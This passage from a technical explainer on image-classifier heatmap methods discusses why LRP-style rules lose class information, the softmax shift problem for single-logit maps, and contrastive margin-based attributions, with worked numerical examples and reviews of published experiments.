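$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.5 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

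Each column sums to 1, because a unit gives away all its relevance. One signal starts at "husky" and the other at "flute", each with a logit of 1:

| Layers passed | Husky | Flute | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.70) | 53° |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.32, 0.68) | 22° |
| 3 | (0.46, 0.54) | (0.36, 0.64) | 11° |
| 4 | (0.392, 0.608) | (0.372, 0.628) | 2° |

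Every step replaces the two vectors with weighted averages of the same two columns, so the vectors can only move closer together. The columns of the first matrix form a cone, and each further multiplication narrows it.

Because the columns sum to 1, the fixed number for each class is its logit. After enough layers, the husky and flute maps are their respective logits times the same $c$. Both maps add up to the correct score, so a method can satisfy completeness while its maps contain no information about the class except that one number. Rescaling the colors removes that number too. A negative logit inverts the map, and Sixt and colleagues sometimes saw the colors flip when they randomized the last layer.

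Negative entries can prevent the collapse. The matrix with columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) also preserves the total, but it widens the angle between the husky and flute signals from 90 to 127 degrees.

### How fast the signal disappears

A theorem about infinitely long chains might not matter for a network with 16 layers, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random positive matrices with sizes modeled on VGG-16. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product pointed in the same direction to within the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Real convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones because a small filter mixes relevance only between neighboring locations.

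They then measured convergence in three real networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network). They replaced the relevance at a high layer with random vectors, propagated these down through the network, and computed the cosine similarity between them at each layer. If a rule preserves information from higher layers, unrelated starting vectors should remain different. For every modified rule they tested except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, the similarity rose to at least 0.99, although one LRP setting with heavily weighted negative contributions ($\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$) converged less on VGG-16. With the $z^+$ rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

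The random-logit test measures the consequence for heatmaps by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class on the same image. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example, the $z^+$ maps of VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", each scaled to run from 0 to 1, had an L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences over the whole map) of 0.000371. This total is less than a tenth of a single brightness step on a screen with 256 levels, so no viewer could tell the two maps apart.

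Binder and colleagues' objections about activity that survives in randomized networks don't apply to this test, because it leaves the network intact. Their point about noise does apply, because a similarity of 0.4 may partly reflect noise in the heatmaps. The test therefore can't rank the methods that pass. But noise would lower the similarity, so it can't explain values near 1.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the problem partly because most test photographs contain one object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. Consistent with their account, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recommended LRP's $z^+$ rule for the deep GoogleNet because it was "more stable" there than a rule that includes negative contributions, though some of that stability may have been convergence.

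### Why other methods keep the class

DeepLIFT also sends back modified scores, but it tracks positive and negative relevance separately, and relevance that passes through a negative weight changes sign in the layer below. To check that this mixing was what kept DeepLIFT from converging, Sixt and colleagues removed it, so that positive relevance used only positive weights and negative relevance only negative ones. The method then split into two chains, and both converged. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between methods because only one part of the method changed.

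Plain gradients don't lose the output because the backward pass multiplies by the actual weights, many of which are negative. The same is true of SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which average such gradients. In ReLU networks with max-pooling, the basic LRP rule is equivalent to gradient times input, so it doesn't lose the output either. Grad-CAM uses the true gradient and stops at the last convolutional layer, so it has no long chain of altered steps. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP have no backward pass, and the last layer always affects the scores they record.

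Passing back some negative relevance doesn't always prevent convergence. LRP with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a popular setting, includes negative contributions but gives positive ones twice the weight. It still converged in the experiments, although the theorem doesn't cover this rule.

### Rules that change from layer to layer

LRP's developers knew about the missing class information before Sixt and colleagues explained it. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, a group that included Binder and Samek, wrote that using an $\alpha\beta$ rule throughout a network was "lacking in class- or object discriminativity". But the basic rule, which keeps the class, gives very noisy maps in deep networks. Their answer was a composite:

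1. Near the output, use the basic rule or a close variant, so that negative relevance survives.
2. In the convolutional layers, use an $\alpha\beta$ rule to suppress noise.
3. At the input, optionally spread each unit's relevance evenly over the pixels that feed it (the flat rule).

They tested the composite by measuring what share of the positive relevance fell inside a box drawn around the object, divided by the box's share of the image. A uniform map scores 1. If half the relevance falls in a box that covers a quarter of the image, the score is 2. They used about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, which can contain several kinds of object, and 50,000 from ImageNet, with one labeled class each:

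| Rule | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, $\alpha = 2$, flat rule at the input | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Composite, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Basic rule in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.94 | 1.64 |
| $z^+$ rule in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |

The composite does best on both collections. The $z^+$ rule does much worse than the composite on Pascal VOC, as one would expect if it highlights every object in the picture, but only slightly worse on ImageNet with the same $\alpha$. The results in the two columns also come from different networks, so the number of objects per picture may not fully explain why the gap is larger on Pascal VOC.

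Sixt and colleagues tested the composite and found that it helped only partly. On VGG-16, the basic rule carries class information through the three fully connected layers, and convergence begins only when the signal reaches the convolutions. Randomizing the weights changed how bright each region of the map was, but the details within a region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent convergence across the whole map. That network has only one fully connected layer, followed in the backward pass by an averaging step that gives every location the same signal. The next layers work on a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so a few small filters can mix the relevance from all over the image.

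A composite map of VGG-16 can brighten the correct side of a photograph with a cat on the left and a dog on the right. Brightening a region is much less useful when the choice is between "husky" and "wolf", because the evidence for both classes lies on the same animal. The reader needs to know which details within the region mattered for each class, but convergence in the convolutional layers removes that information. According to Sixt and colleagues, contrastive versions of LRP, which subtract one map from another, do not remove this convergence.

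### Trading noise against class information

Later composites often replace the $\alpha\beta$ rule with the $\gamma$ rule, as *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) did in the middle layers. The $\gamma$ rule multiplies positive contributions by $1 + \gamma$ before dividing up the relevance. At $\gamma = 0$ it is the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the $z^+$ rule. In the example with contributions 3, 1 and −2, setting $\gamma = 1$ assigns the inputs relevances of 8, 2.7 and −2.7, compared with 12, 4 and −8 under the basic rule and 6, 2 and 0 under the $z^+$ rule.

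Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, studied what this choice costs. Montavon and Müller, two of the five researchers, had helped introduce LRP, and the paper accepts that some backpropagation rules lose the class. It puts the maps for all the classes of one image side by side in a matrix and computes the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which measure the strength of the patterns that make up the maps. If only $\sigma_1$ is above zero, all the maps are rescaled copies of one picture. A small $\sigma_1$ indicates stability, meaning that the method doesn't amplify noise, and large singular values overall indicate sensitivity to the class. The combined score is:

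$$\text{SSM} = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}}{\sigma_1}$$

Its lowest possible value is 1, for maps that are all copies of one another. The four-layer example above comes to 1.0002.

On VGG-16, Maess and colleagues found that LRP with $\gamma = 0.005$ gave noisy maps that differed between classes, while $\gamma = 0.3$ gave clean maps that hardly differed. The score was highest at $\gamma = 0.04$, with a median of 1.24 over 100 images. Integrated gradients reached 1.26 and SmoothGrad 1.31, so LRP had no advantage here.

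The score can detect when maps are copies of one picture, but it can't establish that the differences between maps come from the classes. If each class's map were unrelated random noise, no pattern would dominate, and the score would be far above 1.

In a deletion test, Maess and colleagues removed the 5 percent of pixels with the highest attributions. VGG-16's score for the class fell fastest with $\gamma = 0.3$, the setting they describe as having low sensitivity to the class. A developer who tuned LRP with that test alone would have chosen maps that barely differ between classes.

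### LRP in transformers

Transformers need extra rules for their attention layers, and the choice of rules affects whether heatmaps for different outputs converge again. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) describes a method that starts from the chosen class and passes back only positive contributions. It therefore uses the kind of non-negative steps that caused convergence in image networks. A transformer's skip connections could slow this convergence, so developers need to measure it in each model.

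*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an attention-aware form of LRP that keeps the signs. This form multiplies the input by a modified gradient, and the paper describes it as equivalent to a variant of the basic rule, up to a rescaling of each layer. The convergence theorem doesn't apply to it because its matrices can have negative entries. That removes one reason to expect identical maps for different outputs, but a random-logit test would still be needed to find out whether the maps differ.

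Much of the recent work on transformers deals with missing relevance instead. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early versions did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks between attention layers. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that later versions still ignored positional encoding, the part of the input that tells the model where each word or patch is, so the relevance no longer added up to the score. Fixing this corrects the total but doesn't guarantee that the map depends on the chosen output, since the $z^+$ rule also preserves the total and produced the same map for the cat and spaniel outputs.

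## Why a heatmap for one class cannot explain a choice between two

Unlike a map made with the $z^+$ rule, a gradient or integrated gradients map for "husky" depends on the husky logit. But the classifier's choice between "husky" and "wolf" also depends on the wolf logit, which that map leaves out.

### The margin between two classes

Softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same sum, so the sum cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

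$$\frac{p_a(x)}{p_b(x)} = \frac{\exp S_a(x) \,/ \sum_k \exp S_k(x)}{\exp S_b(x) \,/ \sum_k \exp S_k(x)} = \exp\big(S_a(x) - S_b(x)\big)$$

Taking logarithms gives the margin of the fact $a$ over the foil $b$:

$$M_{ab}(x) = \log \frac{p_a(x)}{p_b(x)} = S_a(x) - S_b(x)$$

Class $a$ is more probable than class $b$ exactly when the margin is positive. The other logits affect both probabilities, but they don't appear in the formula, so they don't affect which of the two is larger.

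The gradient of the margin is $\nabla S_a - \nabla S_b$, and a gradient map for class $a$ shows only the first term. A pixel that raises both logits equally can be the brightest in that map yet have no effect on the margin.

This problem arises when each class has its own logit. A network that only decides between "disease" and "no disease" often has a single logit, equal to $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of disease. That logit is already the margin between the two answers, so a heatmap of it does concern the choice between them.

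### A husky, a wolf and a teapot

Imagine a classifier with three classes and three features, each of which has the value 1 when present and 0 when removed. Every feature adds a fixed amount to each logit, and one photograph contains all three:

| Feature | Husky | Wolf | Teapot | Husky minus wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eyes | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Snow | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.5 |
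| Logit | 6.2 | 5.9 | 0 | 0.3 |

The classifier outputs "husky". Integrated gradients, with a baseline in which all three features are absent, gives exactly the numbers in the husky and wolf columns, and so does occlusion. The husky and wolf maps are both correct, and both give the coat by far the largest value. But the coat contributes 0 to husky's margin of 0.3 over wolf. The eyes contribute 0.8 and the snow −0.5, so the classifier chose "husky" because the eyes outweighed the snow.

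The husky map is especially misleading about the snow, because it shows the snow as weak evidence for "husky" when the snow is the only evidence against "husky" in this comparison.

Removing one feature at a time confirms the arithmetic:

| Removed | Husky | Wolf | Teapot | Odds of husky to wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.574 | 0.425 | 0.001 | 1.35 |
| Coat | 0.490 | 0.363 | 0.147 | 1.35 |
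| Eyes | 0.377 | 0.621 | 0.002 | 0.61 |
| Snow | 0.689 | 0.309 | 0.002 | 2.23 |

Removing the coat lowers the probability of "husky" from 0.574 to 0.490, so a deletion test that tracks this probability would count the coat as evidence for "husky". But the probability of "wolf" falls in the same proportion, and "teapot" gains what both lose, so the odds of "husky" to "wolf" stay at 1.35. Removing the eyes changes the classifier's answer to "wolf".

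The husky map does explain well why the classifier chose husky over teapot. The coat supplies 5.0 of the 6.2 margin between the two logits, and removing it cuts the odds from about 493 to 1 to about 3 to 1. The map works here because no feature affects the teapot logit. In effect, a map of one logit compares its class with a foil whose logit never changes, but the wolf logit does change.

A reader also cannot work out the right answer from the husky map alone. Suppose another classifier has the same husky column, but its wolf logit gets 0.2 from the coat, 1.0 from the eyes and 4.7 from the snow. The wolf logit for this photograph is again 5.9, so all three probabilities are the same. The husky map is also the same, but the explanation is different, because the margin is now 4.8 + 0 − 4.5 and the coat is the reason for choosing "husky".

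### The same probabilities with different maps

The reverse can also happen: two classifiers can agree on every probability for every image and have different husky maps. Let $g(x)$ be any function of the image, and add it to every logit:

$$\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x), \qquad \tilde p_c(x) = \frac{e^{g(x)} \exp S_c(x)}{e^{g(x)} \sum_k \exp S_k(x)} = p_c(x)$$

No probability changes, and neither does any margin. But the gradient of every logit does:

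$$\nabla \tilde S_c(x) = \nabla S_c(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

In the example, let $g$ be −5 when the coat is present and 0 when it is absent. The coat then contributes 0 to "husky", 0 to "wolf" and −5 to "teapot". The logits become 1.2, 0.9 and −5.0, but the probabilities stay at 0.574, 0.425 and 0.001. In the husky map, the eyes now rank first and the coat is blank. No experiment that records only the classifier's probabilities can tell whether the coat contributes 5.0 to "husky" or nothing. The eyes contribute 0.8 to the margin in both versions.

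Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude from this that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". That is right if the question is why the classifier preferred one class to another, but it seems too strong as a general claim. Two networks can produce the same probabilities through different internal computations, and a heatmap for a single logit may correctly describe such a difference.

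The shift also works on a real network. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) used a VGG-19 network trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations of all the feature maps at the top left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. The probabilities and their maps stayed the same, but the Grad-CAM map for the "soccer ball" logit moved from the ball to the upper left corner of the photograph, and the map for the "maze" logit moved to the same corner.

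Lerma and Lucas show only a few photographs. It is also unclear why the maps highlighted only the corner, since Grad-CAM averages gradients over all positions and should have spread the effect to every strongly active region. But the argument depends only on the maps changing while the outputs stay the same.

Training does not protect against such a shift, even in a network that nobody has tampered with. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the shift is zero. Lerma and Lucas point out that further training would therefore not correct the shift.

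Simpler models have the same problem. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) studies models in which each feature adds an amount to each class's logit, and a curve shows how that amount depends on the feature's value. The paper shows six sets of curves for a model with three classes and one feature. In one set all the curves rise, in another they all fall, and in another they oscillate, yet all six sets give identical predictions.

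They also trained such a model on about 4 million births in the United States in 2011, with 12 possible outcomes: survival, ten specific causes of death, and all other causes. The usual display subtracts the logit for "alive" from every other logit. This removes any shift common to all the logits, but it also means that every curve compares a cause of death with "alive". All 11 curves for death fell as birthweight rose to 3,000 grams, and a medical expert asked why the risk did not differ more by cause. Low birthweight raises the odds of nearly every cause of death relative to survival, much as the coat raises the scores for both "husky" and "wolf" relative to "teapot".

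Zhang and colleagues then chose a different shift that makes each curve rise and fall with the average predicted probability of its class. The curves now differed by cause of death, and the smallest babies had a higher predicted risk of dying from respiratory distress but a lower risk of dying in an accident.

### Why single-class maps often look sensible

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest why gradient maps of ordinary networks so often pick out the object, even though the gradient of a logit can be almost anything. Suppose $\exp S_c(x)$ is proportional to the joint probability density of image $x$ and class $c$. Bayes' rule then gives the softmax formula for the probability of the class, so any softmax classifier can also be treated as an implicit model of what the images of each class look like. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of the husky logit shows which changes would make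 the image a more typical picture of a husky under this model. The maps would look sensible when the model happens to resemble the distribution of real photographs.

To test the idea, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, in four ways. One version had a penalty that improved the implicit model, one had a penalty that made it worse, and one had a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by raising a class's logit, and measured how often a separately trained classifier recognized the intended class:

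| Training | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Generated images recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Improved implicit model | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Worsened implicit model | 74.9 | 16.4 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6 | 80.1 |

The network with the worsened implicit model had the noisiest gradient maps, yet it classified photographs more accurately than the network with the improved one. Clean maps are therefore not a sign that a network is good at telling classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret also tested maps of the ordinary network by removing the lowest-ranked pixels and measuring how much accuracy remained. Maps from the networks with the improved implicit model and the gradient penalty did better on this test than the ordinary network's own gradients.

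These results fit the hypothesis but don't rule out other explanations. The penalty on large gradients gave the most recognizable images even though it wasn't designed to act on the implicit model, so smoother gradients may account for some of the improvement. If the hypothesis is right, much of a husky map may reflect what makes a picture a typical photograph of a furry animal, and a wolf map would share most of that.

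Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid maps based on logit gradients where they can. They also recommend that deletion tests track probabilities or accuracy instead of logits, because a logit-based test may be measuring the implicit model.

### Mapping the probability instead

Since a common shift leaves the probabilities alone, an obvious remedy is to map the probability of "husky" instead of its logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the derivative:

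$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \Big( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i} \Big)$$

If a feature affects every logit equally, the bracket is zero. In the example, the derivative of husky's probability is 0.003 for the coat, 0.196 for the eyes and −0.122 for the snow, which is close to what a person asking about the wolf would want. A probability also depends on the other classes' scores, which is an advantage for a contrastive question, although it is the reason Simonyan and colleagues avoided probabilities.

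But the probability also depends on classes other than "wolf". The derivative gives a good result here because "teapot" has a probability of only 0.001. Making an occlusion map of the same probability means removing the coat entirely, which raises the probability of "teapot", so the coat gets a positive attribution of 0.084. A viewer can't tell from the map that this attribution has nothing to do with wolves.

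Probability gradients also shrink when the classifier is nearly certain. With two classes and a margin of 10, the formula multiplies the gradient of the margin by about 0.00005. Lerma and Lucas generally favor probabilities but think methods prone to this problem, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits.

Gradients can still be unreliable after common shifts are removed. Srinivas and Fleuret note that adding a ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss can change its gradient greatly while hardly changing its value. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the value changes by at most 0.001, but the derivative can change by 10. Adding the same ripple to a single logit would disturb the gradient of a margin.

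### Measuring the overlap between class maps

The algebra shows that maps for two classes can share their brightest region. How often they do so in practice is a matter for experiment. Rudin's husky and flute are one photograph, and the random-logit test of Sixt and colleagues compares the correct class with a randomly chosen one, not with its closest rival. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, therefore compared the maps for the two classes that the network considered most probable:

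1. Compute a heatmap for the first class and another for the second class on the same photograph.
2. Keep the 5 percent of pixels with the highest attributions in each.
3. Compute the share of these pixels that the two maps have in common.

If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two sets of $k$ pixels, the overlap is:

$$F = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{k}$$

The measure comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which used it to test how far different explanation methods agree about the same prediction. The researchers had interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation. They counted a low overlap as a bad result, but in the class test a high overlap is the problem.

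Williamson and colleagues sampled 1,000 photographs for each network and kept those that the network classified correctly. They tested Grad-CAM and four relatives, all of which add up weighted feature maps, on four convolutional networks. A method passes if a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test rejects the hypothesis that the median overlap is 50 percent or more. These are the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet, where a value below 0.05 is a pass:

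| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, final normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.8734 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | < 0.0001 | 0.0179 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

CASE, a contrastive method that they introduce in the same paper, passes everywhere.

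Grad-CAM fails on three networks, and on DenseNet the result depends on the layer. Williamson and colleagues attribute the passes at DenseNet's last convolutional layer to sparse, selective activity, because fewer than 20 of its feature maps are active for a typical class, against several hundred in the other networks. But according to *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016), which introduced the design, each layer adds only 32 feature maps, so having nearly 20 active is not especially sparse. The classifier at the end of DenseNet-201 receives 1,920 feature maps, and a heatmap from that one layer covers less than 2 percent of them. Grad-CAM fails at the normalization layer, which contains all 1,920. That failure seems more relevant to explaining the network's decision than the passes at the convolutional layer.

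### What the overlap test establishes

Two random selections of 5 percent of the pixels would share 5 percent of their selected pixels on average, so random noise would easily pass the test. A method whose maps typically overlap by 45 percent, nine times the overlap expected by chance, can also pass.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the maps are identical. Grad-CAM's p-value of 0.87 on ConvNeXt doesn't settle whether they are. The p-values of 1 on ResNet and VGG are more informative, because a one-sided p-value that high means the data strongly favor the opposite conclusion, so the typical overlap on those networks was probably more than half. That is still much weaker than the claim of "nearly identical explanations" in Williamson and colleagues' abstract. Of the 20 combinations of a CAM method and a network, ten pass with DenseNet's convolutional layer and six with its normalization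 layer.

The test is also coarse. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has a 7 by 7 grid, so 5 percent of the picture is about two and a half cells. The result depends almost entirely on whether the two maps peak in the same place, and differences in the other 95 percent of the picture don't affect it.

Score-CAM passes on three of the four networks, so the failure isn't common to all CAM methods. It may pass because it weights the feature maps by probabilities rather than logits. *Score-CAM* (2019) compared the two on a photograph of a dog and a cat. The map for "tiger cat" highlighted both animals when the weights came from logits, but separated them when the weights came from probabilities. If Williamson and colleagues ran the published version, their result fits the algebra above, since evidence that raises every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

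### When high overlap is correct

In the husky example, the coat's pixels rank highest in both maps. If the coat fills more than 5 percent of the photograph and both maps rank its pixels in the same order, the overlap is 100 percent. Grad-CAM would fail the test on many such photographs, even though each map would correctly describe its logit. A map of the wolf logit that left out the coat would score better, even though it would describe that logit incorrectly.

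Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) found something similar in a real network. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, they broke a ResNet-50's internal activity for pictures of beagles into ten recurring patterns and measured how each pattern affected the logits. The network often confuses "beagle" with "English foxhound", and several important patterns raised both logits strongly, so their effects partly canceled in the margin. Visser and colleagues interpret these patterns as evidence of a dog or a hound in general. The network confuses "beagle" with "Rhodesian ridgeback" less often, and more of the patterns clearly favored "beagle" in that comparison. Because beagle and foxhound share several important patterns, faithful maps for the two classes should overlap a good deal.

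High overlap can come from a method whose maps don't depend on the class or from a classifier that uses the same evidence for both classes. Choosing a less similar foil helps to tell these apart. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) compared VGG-16's maps for the most and least probable classes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one example, these classes were "Cardigan Welsh corgi" and "black widow spider". Guided backpropagation still gave rank correlations close to 1. A corgi and a spider share little evidence, so this points to a fault in the method. Grad-CAM's correlations were negative, which means its maps do change with the class when the foil is different enough.

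Selvaraju and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM maps carry some information about the class. People who saw a Guided Grad-CAM map identified the class it was for in 61 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent for guided backpropagation. But maps can depend on the class in this sense and still highlight the animal's coat most strongly for both "husky" and "wolf".

A more direct check is to cover the region that both maps highlight and measure the margin again. In the example, covering the coat leaves the margin at 0.3, which confirms that the coat is shared evidence. If the margin had changed, the coat would have favored one class, which the overlap between the maps did not show. On a real photograph, the fill used to cover the region may itself push the network toward one of the classes, so the check is worth repeating with more than one kind of fill.

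## Heatmaps for the margin between two outputs

The direct way to explain why a classifier chose "husky" over "wolf" is to make a heatmap of the margin, $S_{\text{husky}} - S_{\text{wolf}}$, instead of the husky logit. Most attribution methods can do this unchanged, because the margin is a function of the image, just as a logit is. A gradient method starts its backward pass with 1 at "husky", −1 at "wolf" and 0 at every other class. Occlusion covers each patch in turn and records how far the margin falls.

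For a linear method, the map of the margin is the difference between the two signed maps:

$$\phi_i(S_a - S_b) = \phi_i(S_a) - \phi_i(S_b)$$

In the example with the husky, the wolf and the teapot, this gives the same values as before: 0 for the coat, 0.8 for the eyes and −0.5 for the snow. Shifts common to all the logits cancel out. Visser and colleagues attribute the same margin to patterns of activity inside the network rather than to pixels.

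### Subtract first, process later

The equality holds only for the raw signed numbers. Suppose Grad-CAM's grid has four cells, and the weighted feature maps add up to the totals in the first two columns below. The collar counts slightly against "husky" and strongly against "wolf". The last three columns show the effect of processing each map before subtracting.

| Cell | Husky | Wolf | Margin | Negatives set to 0 | Absolute values | Negatives set to 0, then rescaled |
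|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Coat | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Collar | −1 | −4 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Snow | 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −0.63 |

The collar is the second-strongest evidence for "husky" over "wolf", but Grad-CAM's final ReLU leaves both maps blank there, so their difference is blank too. If the program takes absolute values instead, the collar appears to be evidence for "wolf". If it also divides each map by its own largest value (8 for husky and 4 for wolf), the coat, which has no effect on the margin, seems to favor "wolf".

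The subtraction therefore has to come before any of these steps. The margin map should also keep its signs, because setting negative values to zero would hide the snow, the only evidence for "wolf" in the picture.

### A contrast with every other class

A person who asks "why husky?" without naming a foil may want to know why the classifier preferred "husky" to everything else. The logarithm of the husky probability is one score that includes all the rivals:

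$$\log p_a = S_a - \log \sum_k \exp S_k$$

Its gradient is the gradient of the probability, as given earlier, divided by $p_a$:

$$\nabla \log p_a = \nabla S_a - \sum_k p_k \nabla S_k$$

In the example, the probabilities of husky, wolf and teapot are 0.574, 0.425 and 0.001. For the coat, the formula gives 5.0 minus an average of 4.994, or about 0.006. The eyes get 0.341 and the snow gets −0.212.

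These numbers are smaller than the margin's 0.8 and −0.5 because the average includes "husky" itself. Separating out that term gives:

$$\nabla \log p_a = (1 - p_a) \Big( \nabla S_a - \sum_{s \ne a} \alpha_s \nabla S_s \Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_a}$$

The rivals' weights $\alpha_s$ add up to 1, and "wolf" has 99.7 percent of the total. The large bracket comes to 0.014, 0.801 and −0.498, almost the same as the values for the margin over "wolf". It is also the gradient of the log odds of "husky", $\log \frac{p_a}{1 - p_a}$. Gradient maps of the probability, its logarithm and the log odds therefore differ only by a positive factor, which disappears when a program rescales the colors.

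The log odds seem the best of the three scores, because their gradient has no factor that shrinks as the classifier becomes certain.

The same formula works for a smaller group of foils $G$, such as all the other dogs:

$$S_a - \log \sum_{s \in G} \exp S_s$$

If $G$ contains only "wolf", this is the ordinary margin, and if it contains every class except "husky", it is the log odds.

The three maps are proportional only for methods that use the gradient at the image itself. Integrated gradients also uses the gradient along the path from the baseline. At a baseline with every feature absent, the three classes in the example are equally probable, so "teapot" has a substantial probability along the first part of the path. Integrated gradients of the husky probability gives the coat 0.14, the eyes 0.20 and the snow −0.10. The coat is prominent again, although it has almost no effect on the probability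 near the image. Integrated gradients of the margin still gives 0, 0.8 and −0.5.

### Contrast with a "non-husky" unit

The early contrastive methods used neither of these scores. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, started from excitation backpropagation, which passes a signal down by LRP's $z^+$ rule, counting only positive contributions. For an output unit such as "elephant", they imagined a second unit, "non-elephant", with all its incoming weights reversed in sign. They subtracted the second unit's map from the first and set negative values to zero. If $P_0$ selects the output unit, $P_1$ contains the shares for the top layer, $\bar P_1$ contains the shares with reversed weights, and $P_2$ to $P_{n-1}$ belong to the lower layers, the map before clipping is:

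$$P_0 \, (P_1 - \bar P_1) \, P_2 \cdots P_{n-1}$$

Suppose three units contribute 3, 1 and −1 to "elephant". The shares for "elephant" are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and those for "non-elephant" are 0, 0 and 1. The differences are 0.75, 0.25 and −1, so the opposing evidence counts as much as all the supporting evidence together, although it is only a quarter the size.

This method compares the evidence for one class with the evidence against that same class. It doesn't use any other class's logit, so its map for "husky" would stay the same if someone changed the wolf unit's weights. With a linear method, the contrast would only double the map's values, since $S_a - (-S_a) = 2S_a$. Zhang and colleagues found that adding the contrast left the accuracy of class activation maps (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM, at 61.9 percent.

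They tested their method with the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest point of a map falls on an object of the named class. On difficult photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, where the object was small and another kind of object was present, the contrast raised pointing accuracy with GoogLeNet from 60.4 to 72.3 percent. Always pointing at the center scored 42.6 percent. Without normalization of the shares, accuracy fell to 41.6 percent.

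The game tests whether a map can locate an object, such as an elephant next to a zebra. Zhang and colleagues also used the maps to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs. On this task, the contrast raised the error rate from 38.7 to 57.0 percent, because the contrastive maps usually highlighted only the most distinctive part of the object.

### Contrastive LRP

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied the idea to LRP. They too had noticed that the $z^+$ rule gives almost identical maps for different classes. Their contrastive version subtracts a second map and clips the result:

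$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0, \; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

The second map can come from a unit with reversed weights, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, or from all the other classes. If it comes from the other classes, each of those $N - 1$ classes starts with relevance $S_a/(N-1)$, regardless of its logit. Positive and negative relevance then cancel, so before clipping the combined map sums to zero instead of to the margin.

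The forced balance can distort the result. If "husky" and "wolf" were the only classes in the example, with logits of 6.2 and 5.9, the method would scale the wolf map up to total 6.2 as well. This would raise the coat's value in the wolf map from 5.0 to 5.25, so the coat would end up at −0.25, as slight evidence for "wolf". The method compares how each class's evidence is distributed over the image but ignores which class has more evidence.

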